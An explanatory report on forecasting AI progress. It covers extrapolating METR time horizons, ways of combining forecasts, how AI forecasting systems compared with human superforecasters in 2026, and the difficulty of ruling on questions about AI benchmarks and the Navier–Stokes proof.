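Extrapolating a trend can produce too low a forecast, even in a field where the numbers keep rising and the method seems well suited. In January 2026 a researcher who now works at METR forecast the longest 50% time horizon any model would have at the end of the year. The best model's was then about five hours. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied slightly under 20 hours by December. Because recent progress might have been faster, the researcher chose a middle estimate of 24 hours,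 with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and the same chance of more than about 40. In February METR put Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), the researcher concluded that the forecast was already much too conservative and now guessed more than 100 hours.

The forecast depends heavily on the slope of the trend line, and even the past slope is uncertain. In January, METR re-estimated its time horizons for the same models using a larger set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days, compared with 165 days using the old tasks. Over ten months, time horizons would grow fivefold at the new rate and 3.6-fold at the old one.

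The slope of a trend can also change. In November 2026, after eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, METR reported that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with much uncertainty. Many forecasters had expected less. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's finding because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warned that progress in the comparison period may have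 been unusually slow.

Other analysts expect growth to slow. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but predicts a slower pace from 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent growth came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Companies could expand this training very quickly while it used little of their computing power, but not once it takes up a large share.

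Forecasters also choose the shape of the trend line. METR compared several shapes on its data up to March 2025, and steady doubling fitted much better than a straight line. An S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, would also look like steady doubling in its early years. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR does not use one because, without any sign of a slowdown in the data, tiny changes in the measurements produce very different estimates of where the curve levels off.

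A trend may be correct but measure something other than what the organisation needs to forecast. OpenAI has published data on the length of tasks its AI systems complete in its own research. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, this length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. The insurer's old, untidy software has little in common with METR's self-contained tasks, so OpenAI's data may be the better guide to the insurer's bill.

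### Why steady progress can look sudden

A forecaster can also go wrong by drawing the trend line on the wrong scale. Benchmark scores run from 0% to 100%, so they cannot rise in a straight line forever. Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, often work better. Scores of 2%, 50% and 80% correspond to odds of about 0.02, 1 and 4.

Suppose an AI system's odds of solving a typical problem triple every year. Its progress is steady in log-odds, a scale on which every tripling of the odds is a step of the same size, but its yearly gains in percentage points are uneven.

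| Year | Score | Gain in the past year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2% | |
| 1 | 6% | 4 points |
| 2 | 16% | 10 points |
| 3 | 36% | 20 points |
| 4 | 62% | 26 points |
| 5 | 83% | 21 points |
| 6 | 94% | 11 points |

A forecaster who looks at the first two scores and adds four points a year will expect 18% in year 4, when the actual score is 62%. One who extends the jump between years 3 and 4 will expect 114% in year 6. People watching this benchmark would probably report that AI was useless at first, then made a breakthrough, and finally stalled, although the rate of progress never changed.

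To calculate an AI model's time horizon, METR first estimates how long each of its tasks takes a skilled human. It then fits a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. This length has no upper limit, so the trend in time horizons can continue for as long as METR has tasks that are hard enough.

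### From 12 hours to a probability

The February result, used here as a worked example, is for the 50% time horizon, which is much longer than the 80% horizon in the insurer's question. The forecaster wants to know how long the time horizon will be in December 2026, ten months later.

With a doubling time of 7 months, the long-run average, 12 hours grows to 32 in ten months (12 × 2^(10/7)). A doubling time of 4 months, close to METR's more recent figure, gives 68 hours. Tenfold growth per year, equivalent to a doubling time of 3.6 months, gives 82 hours.

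The starting value of 12 hours is very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval, a range meant to allow for measurement error, runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so METR could not put a tight upper limit on its ability. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) points out that the recent acceleration could therefore be real or a statistical artefact.

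| Doubling time | If the start was 5.3 hours | If it was 12 hours | If it was 66 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 14 hours | 32 hours | 178 hours |
| 4 months | 30 hours | 68 hours | 373 hours |
| 3.6 months | 36 hours | 82 hours | 453 hours |

The choice of doubling time changes this forecast by a factor of about 2.5, and the choice of starting value changes it by a factor of more than 12. People who argue only about how fast AI is improving therefore overlook the larger source of uncertainty.

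To get a probability, the forecaster can replace the interval with a few starting values that she considers equally likely, say 7, 10, 12, 19 and 35 hours. These extend further above 12 than below it, as METR's interval does. She combines each with the three doubling times, which she also treats as equally likely, to get 15 possible futures. The time horizon passes 100 hours in the four futures where it starts at 19 or 35 hours and grows at either of the two faster rates. Her probability is therefore 4 in 15, or 27%. If she had used 12 hours as the only starting value, none of her futures would have reached 100 hours, and she might have called that outcome practically impossible.

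Eleven of the 15 futures pass a threshold of 40 hours, which gives a probability of 73%. A twelfth misses by less than half an hour and would have raised the probability to 80%, so the last few percentage points mean little. The weights given to the doubling times matter more. Someone who trusts only the 7-month doubling time would put the chance of passing 100 hours at zero, while someone who rules out that doubling time would put it at 40%. A careful forecaster would also use many more values and allow for the possibility that the trend breaks.

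The forecaster also has to follow the exact wording of the question. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so the chance that it will publish a figure above 100 hours may be well below the chance that some AI system has a time horizon that long.

### Combining five estimates

Providers rarely rely on one forecaster. Suppose five forecasters estimate the chance that the insurer will see a cheaper offer at 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 80%. The insurer wants one number, and there are several ways to combine the five, including the mean, which is 40%, and the median, which is 30%. The clause that lets it renegotiate the price is worth buying if the chance is above 35%, so the choice of method decides whether the insurer buys it.

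| Method | Result | Buy the clause? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median (the middle answer) | 30% | No |
| Plain average | 40% | Yes |
| Average of log-odds | 37% | Yes |
| The same, with the 30% forecaster counted four times for a better record | 34% | No |
| Average of log-odds, pushed away from 50% | 31% | No |

The **median** ignores how extreme the other answers are, which helps when some people answer carelessly. If the highest forecaster had said 99% instead of 80%, the median would still be 30%. Bridgewater, an investment firm, compared the median with the plain average on one set of questions (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025, *AIA Forecaster*). It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. For members of the public, the median scored 0.145 and the average 0.159. For superforecasters,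 the median scored 0.111 and the average 0.112, so the choice hardly mattered.

For the **average of log-odds**, the provider converts each forecast to odds, which here are 0.11, 0.25, 0.43, 1.5 and 4. It then multiplies the five together and takes the fifth root, which gives odds of 0.59, or 37%. This method gives more weight to forecasts near 0% or 100% than the plain average does. If the lowest forecaster had said 1% instead of 10%, the plain average would fall only from 40% to 38%, but the average of log-odds would fall from 37% to 27%. The larger drop is reasonable if the forecaster has good grounds for such confidence, since 1% is a far stronger claim than 10%, but it does harm if the forecaster is careless.

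**Weighting by record** gives more influence to forecasters who have been accurate before. In the example, the forecaster who said 30% has the best record, so their forecast is counted four times, which moves the result from 37% to 34%. The provider needs a long record to set these weights, because otherwise it will mostly reward luck.

The last method **pushes the result away from 50%**. When each forecaster knows something the others don't, each is cautious because of what they are missing. The group as a whole is missing less, so its forecast should be further from 50% than the average member's. Providers can make this adjustment by multiplying the log-odds by a number above 1. With a factor of 1.5, the insurer's 37% becomes 31%. This isn't justified if all five forecasters have read the same three articles, because the group then knows no more than any one member. The adjustment also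 lowers any forecast that is below 50%, which is a risk for questions about AI because forecasts of AI progress have often been too low already.

No method is best for every group. But a provider who chooses one after seeing the five numbers can get either contract, so the client should ask beforehand which method the provider will use.

### What forecasters learn from each other

Five answers ranging from 10% to 80% suggest that the forecasters know different things or understand the question differently. Many providers therefore treat the first round as provisional. The forecasters answer privately, so that nobody follows the most senior person, and write down their reasons. They then read each other's reasons and answer again.

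The 10% might have come from a superforecaster who had looked up past contract prices but did not know that two of the three firms were already using AI agents for routine repairs. The 80% might have come from an outsourcing specialist who knew about the agents but had not considered how slowly such savings usually reach the customer. Once they explain their reasoning to each other, each has a reason to revise their forecast, but neither has to. If they still disagree, the client learns which fact the forecast depends on.

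Experts are often poor forecasters even in their own field, as Alur and colleagues note. They tend to be better at judging what a piece of evidence means. The METR researcher, for example, distrusted the 12-hour estimate but knew the data behind it. METR had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. Someone outside METR would have found it harder to judge how far to trust the estimate.

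Superforecasters are better at choosing base rates and at not overreacting. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. But AI experts have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters in the past, according to Astral Codex Ten, so a panel on AI progress needs both groups.

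Discussion seems to improve forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) cites randomised trials from the research project that preceded the company, in which teams consistently beat individuals. But after a discussion, forecasters have most of their information in common, which weakens the case for pushing their combined answer away from 50%.

### Inside an AI forecasting system

Anyone can ask a chatbot for a probability, but the answer may change from one attempt to the next. The model may miss an important article or settle on a poor base rate. Forecasting systems try to reduce these errors with a fixed procedure. Bridgewater's system would handle the insurer's price question roughly like this:

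1. Several copies of a language model, called agents, research the question separately. Each decides what to search for and uses the results to choose its next search.
2. Each agent writes down its reasons and a probability.
3. A supervising agent looks for disagreements and runs new searches to settle them. If two agents have assumed different labour costs for the same firm, it looks up the real figure.
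4. A formula pushes the result away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge. They may answer 60% where 85% would be right.

Other systems first divide the question into parts. A system from the company Cassi writes sub-questions, searches for recent material on each and discards anything irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives the final answer. The AI entrant that won a Metaculus tournament in 2025 wrote one report on base rates and another on the details of the case, then made five predictions using three models. When FutureSearch's system forecast whether colds would halve by 2040, it looked separately at the biology, the project's timetable and people's willingness to use a prevention product. All three had to go well for colds to halve, which helps to explain the low probability it gave.

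In Bridgewater's tests, a supervising agent that only read all the forecasts and chose a number did worse than a plain average because it gave too much weight to unusual opinions. It became useful only once it had to look things up. On questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events, searching improved the Brier score from 0.116 to 0.085. However, these tests used past events, so a search could accidentally turn up the answer. Alur and colleagues estimate that this happened in about 1.65% of search results.

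In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus tried combining forecasts from different numbers of bots. Groups of two to ten did better than the best single bot, but groups of 30 or more did clearly worse than the small groups because they included weaker bots.

Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) estimates that good tools improve a bot's forecasts by about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, the middle of a range from about six to twelve. The estimate is based on a tournament in autumn 2025, in which the five best bots with added tools beat a simple bot that used the same kind of model by 5 to 11 points per question on Metaculus' scale. The underlying models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. The estimate may be a little high, because the top five in any contest have usually had some luck, but tools seem to have improved since then. The best simple bot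 came second among 96 entrants in the second quarter of 2025, but only 18th among 173 in spring 2026.

### How AI systems did against people in 2026

Three contests in 2026 compared AI systems with good human forecasters, and each had a different design.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs **ForecastBench**, a test that every two weeks sets 500 new questions about the future, so no system can have seen the answers. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly published figures such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting sites and prediction markets and often concern one-off events. For the human comparison, 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024. AI systems answer different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty.

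In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters. Cassi's system did best. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was around 15%. These results are consistent with parity, but also with a small advantage for either side. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, Cassi's system was also the first named system to be ahead of them on market questions.

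The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended the past rate of improvement in a straight line and projected that LLMs would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. Parity came a little earlier than the November 2026 estimate. The straight line worked well here, probably because the gap was small and the trend did not have to be extended far.

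The Metaculus Cup is a contest in which hundreds of people and AI systems forecast the same events over about four months. They can revise their answers, and those closest to the truth for longest win the most points. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. In the summer cup, which ended in September, AI systems came first, second and fifth. Metaculus users had given a bot a 15% chance of winning it. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them.

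A forecasting cup is a less strict test than its name suggests. It has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects the results, and the best human forecasters may not enter. Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

The strictest comparison was the spring 2026 tournament, where Metaculus set ten of its professional forecasters against a team of ten bots on 99 questions. It chose the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on these 99 could not affect the selection. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, and the bots could not see their forecasts. The professionals won by 1.25 points per question, a gap small enough to be due to chance, compared with 20 points a year earlier. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

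Across the contests, the best AI systems did about as well as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months, so the insurer can reasonably pay a few dollars for such a forecast rather than thousands. But the insurer's own questions take twenty months or more to resolve.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment disputes the claim of parity. It sells the work of human superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections can be checked.

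Its first complaint is that the superforecasters answered once, in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, whereas Good Judgment's clients pay for teams that discuss and revise their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The Metaculus tournament avoids much of this problem, since its professionals were forecasting in 2026 and could talk to each other, and they finished only narrowly ahead.

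Good Judgment also objects to ForecastBench's questions. Many concern weather, sport or finance, where a machine can process more data than a person. Even some "market questions" are like this, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Clients more often ask about new situations with little data. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) adds that the questions resolved so far lean towards short horizons, and that with so many AI entries, one may eventually beat the human score by luck.

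A further objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants the current price for each market question, which is in effect the bettors' probability. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, followed those prices almost exactly. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested this by calculating the score an entrant would get by submitting the price unchanged. Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than that. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, did slightly better, and no other entrant came close. So most AI systems would have improved their scores by copying, but the leading one seems to have added something of its own.

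The objection about short horizons is the hardest to answer because good AI forecasting systems have not existed long enough to have a record over several years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people are still better at forecasting that far ahead. His view carries some weight because it goes against the commercial interest of his employer, which sells such systems.

### Questions with an "if"

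The insurer also wants conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a cheaper offer if METR reports a 40-hour time horizon. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer these, but skill at ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about mid-2025 and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and still rated the systems below top superforecasters in 2026.

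Such forecasts are hard to check because only one version of history happens. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a computer game in which civilisations compete. An AI system reads a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and forecasts what will happen later. The researchers can then go back to the saved game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and play on to see what difference it makes.

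One of the models Lee and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions. Adding an "if" that changed nothing left the score about the same, at 0.165, so the wording alone did not make its forecasts worse. When the researchers changed the government in the game, its score rose to 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Forecasts also tended to be worse for events further ahead. Across nine models, the average score on ordinary questions rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns. Lee and colleagues describe the tests with changed games as demonstrations, and skill at Freeciv may not carry over to the real world. The models are also older than the best systems of late 2026.

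## Deciding what happened

After the deadline for the insurer's METR question, someone has to look at the evidence and rule yes or no. Most rulings take a few minutes. But AI tests and categories change quickly, so even a carefully worded question can have no obvious answer when its deadline arrives.

### From the deadline to the ruling

The arbiter, who decides the outcome, starts with the source named in the criteria and considers only what it had published by the deadline. If the source has closed or no longer reports the figure, the arbiter uses the fallback. The arbiter then sends the client and the provider a provisional ruling with the evidence and reasons. Either can appeal within a fixed time, such as two weeks, to a second arbiter or a small panel. If neither the source nor the fallback settles the question, the arbiter annuls it, and no forecast on it counts.

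The company FutureSearch has measured how long this work takes and how often it goes wrong. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about late 2025 and rule on them in January 2026. An expert forecaster then ruled on 100 of them with some help from AI, taking an average of 13 minutes each. At that pace, the insurer's five questions would take about an hour, not counting any audit of its change log.

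In the automated procedure, three copies of a language model searched the web and ruled separately. They disagreed on 131 of the 1,499 questions, which a different model then decided. The expert checked 100 of the rulings and found four errors. Two gave the wrong outcome, and two gave an outcome to questions that should have been annulled. Only three questions in the sample needed annulling, so the AI system missed two of the three. Without the tiebreaker it would have annulled none of the full set, because the first model tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. An AI arbiter is probably good enough for routine questions, but a person should check any question whose source has changed or stopped publishing.

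Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their AI-written questions need annulling, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus. Their estimate is based on only three annulled questions, so the true rate could also be as high as 8%. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one of the three. For the other two, the permitted sources did not publish the figures, which someone could have found out before asking the questions.

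### Who rules

Kalshi, a prediction market, settles disputes itself, as do most of its competitors. This is quick and lets the same staff apply the rules consistently. A market also earns money from traders on both sides, so it usually has little reason to prefer one answer. A forecasting provider that rules on its own questions has more reason to, because every ruling changes its own record.

A council of experts can decide questions for which no published figure exists, such as whether AGI has arrived. LEAP's panelists will do this at the end of 2030, when they vote on which scenario best matches the state of AI. The same panelists forecast the result of that vote and earn rewards for accuracy, so each has a small interest in the outcome. This hardly matters with several hundred voters, but it would matter a great deal in a council of three, so a client that sets up such a small council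 should choose people who have made no forecast on the question.

Polymarket, another prediction market, sends disputes to an outside service called UMA, where holders of a digital token vote. People with more tokens have more votes, and most voters are anonymous. The Wall Street Journal reports that Garrick Wilhelm bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not agree to a cease-fire. Israel then reached a truce with the Lebanese government. Wilhelm read the rules as requiring a deal with Hezbollah itself, but voters cast 87% of the tokens for the view that the truce covered Hezbollah, so he lost.

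UMA voters can rule on bets in which they hold a stake. The Journal compared Polymarket's data with blockchain records and linked at least 60% of active voters over the past year to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest token holdings accounted for more than half the votes. UMA fines people who vote with the minority, which is meant to push them towards the correct answer, but it also gives small holders a reason to follow the largest ones, regardless of the bet's rules.

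These figures show conflicts of interest, but they don't show that the conflicts changed any ruling. The foundation behind UMA says it has never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and Polymarket says only 0.2% of its contracts go to a vote. One voter, who calls himself Scout, admitted to the Journal that he routinely bet on disputes while voting on them. He argued that voters without a stake spend "five minutes max" on a dispute, while people like him have a reason to research it properly. He has a point about effort, but a client can get that effort more simply by paying an arbiter for the time.

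Polymarket's own staff resolved disputes until early 2022, when the company reached a settlement with an American regulator. Giving that job to a scattered group of token holders was partly a legal convenience, because it strengthened the company's argument that it was an offshore platform outside American rules.

When a provider supports a forecast with a market price, that price may reflect doubt about how the contract will be settled as well as doubt about the event. A trader who is sure that an event will happen may still pay only 90 cents for a contract worth a dollar, because UMA's voters might rule strangely. Polymarket has occasionally overruled UMA. It also issues "clarifications" while betting is under way, so early and late prices may refer to slightly different questions.

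### When the measure moves

The insurer's question has an independent source and a clear threshold, but METR keeps improving how it calculates time horizons. In February 2026, it first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. On 3 March it fixed a mistake in its statistical model that had inflated the time horizons of the strongest models, and the estimate fell to 11 hours 59 minutes, usually quoted as 12 hours. If a question had asked whether METR would report at least 13 hours by the end of February, an arbiter who checked the website on 1 March would have ruled yes, but one who checked on 4 March would have found a figure below the threshold.

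The estimate can change even if nobody has made a mistake. METR's margin of error for this model runs from 5 to 66 hours, and Joel Becker of METR told Lee that one task more or fewer might have changed the first estimate to 8 or 20 hours. METR (2026) also tried other reasonable methods on the same test results. Leaving out the tasks that anyone can look up online reduced the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes. Other ways of drawing the curve raised the 80% time horizons of recent models by up to 100%. The insurer's question uses the 80% figure, so a change of method could raise the same model's result from 25 hours to 40.

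Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people affect the growth rate of AI time horizons less than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A question about how fast time horizons are growing is therefore easier to settle fairly than one about whether they have reached 40 hours, though it is further from what the insurer wants to know.

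METR also replaces its tasks. When it enlarged the set in January 2026, METR (2026) raised its estimates for GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. An arbiter could not have converted the old figures into new ones by multiplying them all by the same number.

A larger change came on 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a new set of tasks. These tasks are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some require judgement. For example, METR asked AI models to design tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A model can look much more or less capable depending on whether a headline figure includes such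 tasks.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The insurer's 40-hour question requires the 80% time horizon, but press reports usually quote the 50% horizon, which is much longer for the same model. A manager who relies on this article might therefore conclude too early that the question has resolved yes.

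The insurer's criteria use the newest version of METR's tests. The provider made its forecasts in the spring, so the ruling will depend on tasks that its forecasters had never seen. But the old version had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so its results would not have been reliable at 40 hours.

### When the test changes or disappears

Several other cases come from a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI. Around the start of 2025, it asked 421 people to forecast how far AI would progress by the end of the year. Epoch AI later published an analysis of the answers and rulings.

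OpenAI's framework for tracking dangerous abilities covered four areas of risk, each graded from low to critical. One question was whether the grade for persuasion, a model's ability to change people's minds, would rise from medium to high. The median forecast was 40%. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, and the organisers annulled the question. They could have avoided annulling it with a rule that the last published grade counts, which would have made the answer no. But forecasters who gave a low probability would then have scored well because of an administrative decision, even if the models had become far more persuasive. The source was also weak from the start, because OpenAI graded models that it sold.

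Another question was what the best score would be on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning tasks on which 0 is the starting point and 1 is the level of a human expert. The organisers ruled that the answer was 1.13, close to the median forecast of 1.1, but that score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Its overall score would have been 0.95 if it had averaged 0.5 on the other two tasks, or 1.32 if it had averaged 1.8. The forecast may have been as accurate as it looks, but five tasks are too few to confirm it. Epoch AI also points out that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher than Gemini if somebody had tested them.

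Epoch AI first reported the best score on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, as 66.3%, then corrected it to 72.6% after writing its analysis. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled the error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. It would also have changed the answer to a yes/no question with a 70% threshold from no to yes. The article's appendix still gives the old score, which a hurried arbiter could easily use by mistake.

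LiveCodeBench Pro, the set of difficult programming problems from the LEAP survey, is designed to change as its maintainers add new problems. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the set for the third quarter of 2025. A score of 53% is also quoted for late 2025, but its origin is unclear. On a set of 15 problems, these scores would mean five and eight solved, a difference of three that a different model or a different quarter's problems could easily produce. An arbiter ruling on "the LiveCodeBench Pro score" therefore needs to know which set, model and date the question means.

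The Forecasting Research Institute decided that later, lower scores would not cancel the 33%, so the answer to its question about the best score would be at least 33%. This is a sensible reading of "best", but it means that if one quarter's problems are easy, a high score on them counts permanently. This becomes more likely as the maintainers publish more problem sets.

### When the best system is not in the results

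AI companies often have stronger models than those they sell. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR, during its eleven weeks at Anthropic, saw test scores for three internal models that were better than anything available to the public. METR's time horizon page covers only public models, and not all of them. METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable systems, and at one point in 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. An evaluation also takes at least a week or two, so a strong model released just before the insurer's deadline would not be evaluated in time.

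A client must decide whether it cares about the published figure or the ability behind it. Public models are a reasonable choice for the insurer, because outsourcing firms can use only what they can buy. A government agency worried about what an AI company can do internally would need other evidence, such as a report by an inspector with access to the company's internal models.

### Did AI solve a Millennium Prize Problem?

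The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether the equations can break down, with part of the fluid moving infinitely fast. In September 2026 an AI system proved that they can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presents the proof and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and that writing and checking the Lean version took another 17.

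Suppose a client had asked in January, "Will AI solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2026?" Whether the answer is yes depends on the question's criteria, even though the proof itself is not in doubt.

| What the criteria require | Does the September proof qualify? |
| --- | --- |
| AI assists in solving a problem | Yes |
| An AI system produces a proof that a computer has checked | Yes |
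| An AI system solves the problem "independently" | Depends on what "independently" means |
| Mathematicians credit the AI system with the solution | Open to dispute |
| The equations break down with no outside force on the fluid | No |
| A peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof by the deadline | Only if a journal is unusually quick |
| The Clay Mathematics Institute awards the prize by the deadline | No |

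The difference between "solve" and "assist" nearly mattered. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but took part in a personal capacity, had spent almost a year on related problems using AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. They proved breakdown for three sets of equations, the last of which describes a fluid without friction. If they had settled the full problem first, the answer would have been yes under "assist" but debatable under "solve".

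Credit is harder to settle. Buckmaster says that OpenAI turned to the problem only after hearing about his work. He also says he got no answer when he asked whether its model had been trained on the drafts that he and Alpöge had entered into OpenAI's coding tool. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called his allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*. OpenAI does say that rumours of solved Millennium problems helped to prompt its effort. An arbiter could take "independently" to mean that no person wrote any of the proof. It could also mean that the AI system relied on no human ideas, but hardly any mathematician has met that standard. Quanta Magazine traces the belief that such equations might break down partly to a 2013 result by Thomas Hou and Guo Luo on fluids without friction.

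The outside force matters because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, accepts four forms of answer. Two of them allow a gentle outside force on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof for the full equations uses one of those two. Most mathematicians study the fluid without an outside force, so if a question asks about "the Navier–Stokes problem" without mentioning Clay's forms, experts may disagree about the answer.

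Clay's rules require a proof to have been published for at least two years before it can win a prize, so no proof from September 2026 could win one by December. The institute had not accepted the solution by 9 September, according to TekCrispy's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved a Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* reports that OpenAI does not plan to claim the $1 million anyway. The client would therefore learn about the institute's timetable rather than about AI from a question that depends on the award.

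Real questions on the subject differ in these ways. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires both independence and publication in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. When 17 people had made forecasts, their median estimate was December 2035. A proof alone does not satisfy the question, so the September proof does not make that date wrong by nine years. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) mentions neither condition in its headline, and users gave it a 38% chance in November 2025.

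Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* requires a peer-reviewed paper or a submission that Clay has accepted, and allows people to "design, train, fine‑tune or prompt" the model. A companion question, Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, has almost the same criteria but does not list prompting. OpenAI's staff told their agents which problems to work on, so a strict arbiter could accept the proof under the first question and reject it under the second, probably because of a single overlooked word.

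In these examples, the deadlines that passed before the proof fell in mid-2025. Manifold users asked whether AI would receive credit for solving one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems by the end of June that year. The question resolved no. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa), a Metaculus version, stood at 1%. The Manifold ruling was easy because nothing had happened. But its list of the six remaining problems left out P versus NP, perhaps the best known in computer science, and named a "Diophantine Equation" instead. Such mistakes often go unnoticed until the event occurs. If AI had solved P versus NP that spring, the arbiter would have had to choose between the list and the question's obvious intention.

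A client who wants to know what AI can do should ask for a computer-checked proof of one of Clay's listed statements. The criteria should let people choose the problem and instruct the system, but not write any of the proof. An expert still has to confirm that the computer-checked statement matches Clay's. A journal publisher may care more about authorship and peer review, and would need the slower question.

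### How missing and late rulings distort a record

Annulling questions does little harm if they are a random sample, but selective annulment can make a provider look better calibrated than it is. Suppose a provider gives 80% to each of 100 events and 74 of them happen, so its forecasts were somewhat too high. If it then annuls eight questions, all about events that didn't happen, 74 of the remaining 92 events happened. That is about 80%, so the provider now looks well calibrated. It has annulled no more questions than is usual on Metaculus, and each of its reasons may sound fair.

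A forecasting record can be distorted without any bad faith. Lee notes that AI companies stopped reporting scores on the MMLU exam, presumably because the scores had stopped rising. The arbiter may then have to annul a question that depends on a later score. Fast progress can therefore remove questions on which people who expected it would have done well.

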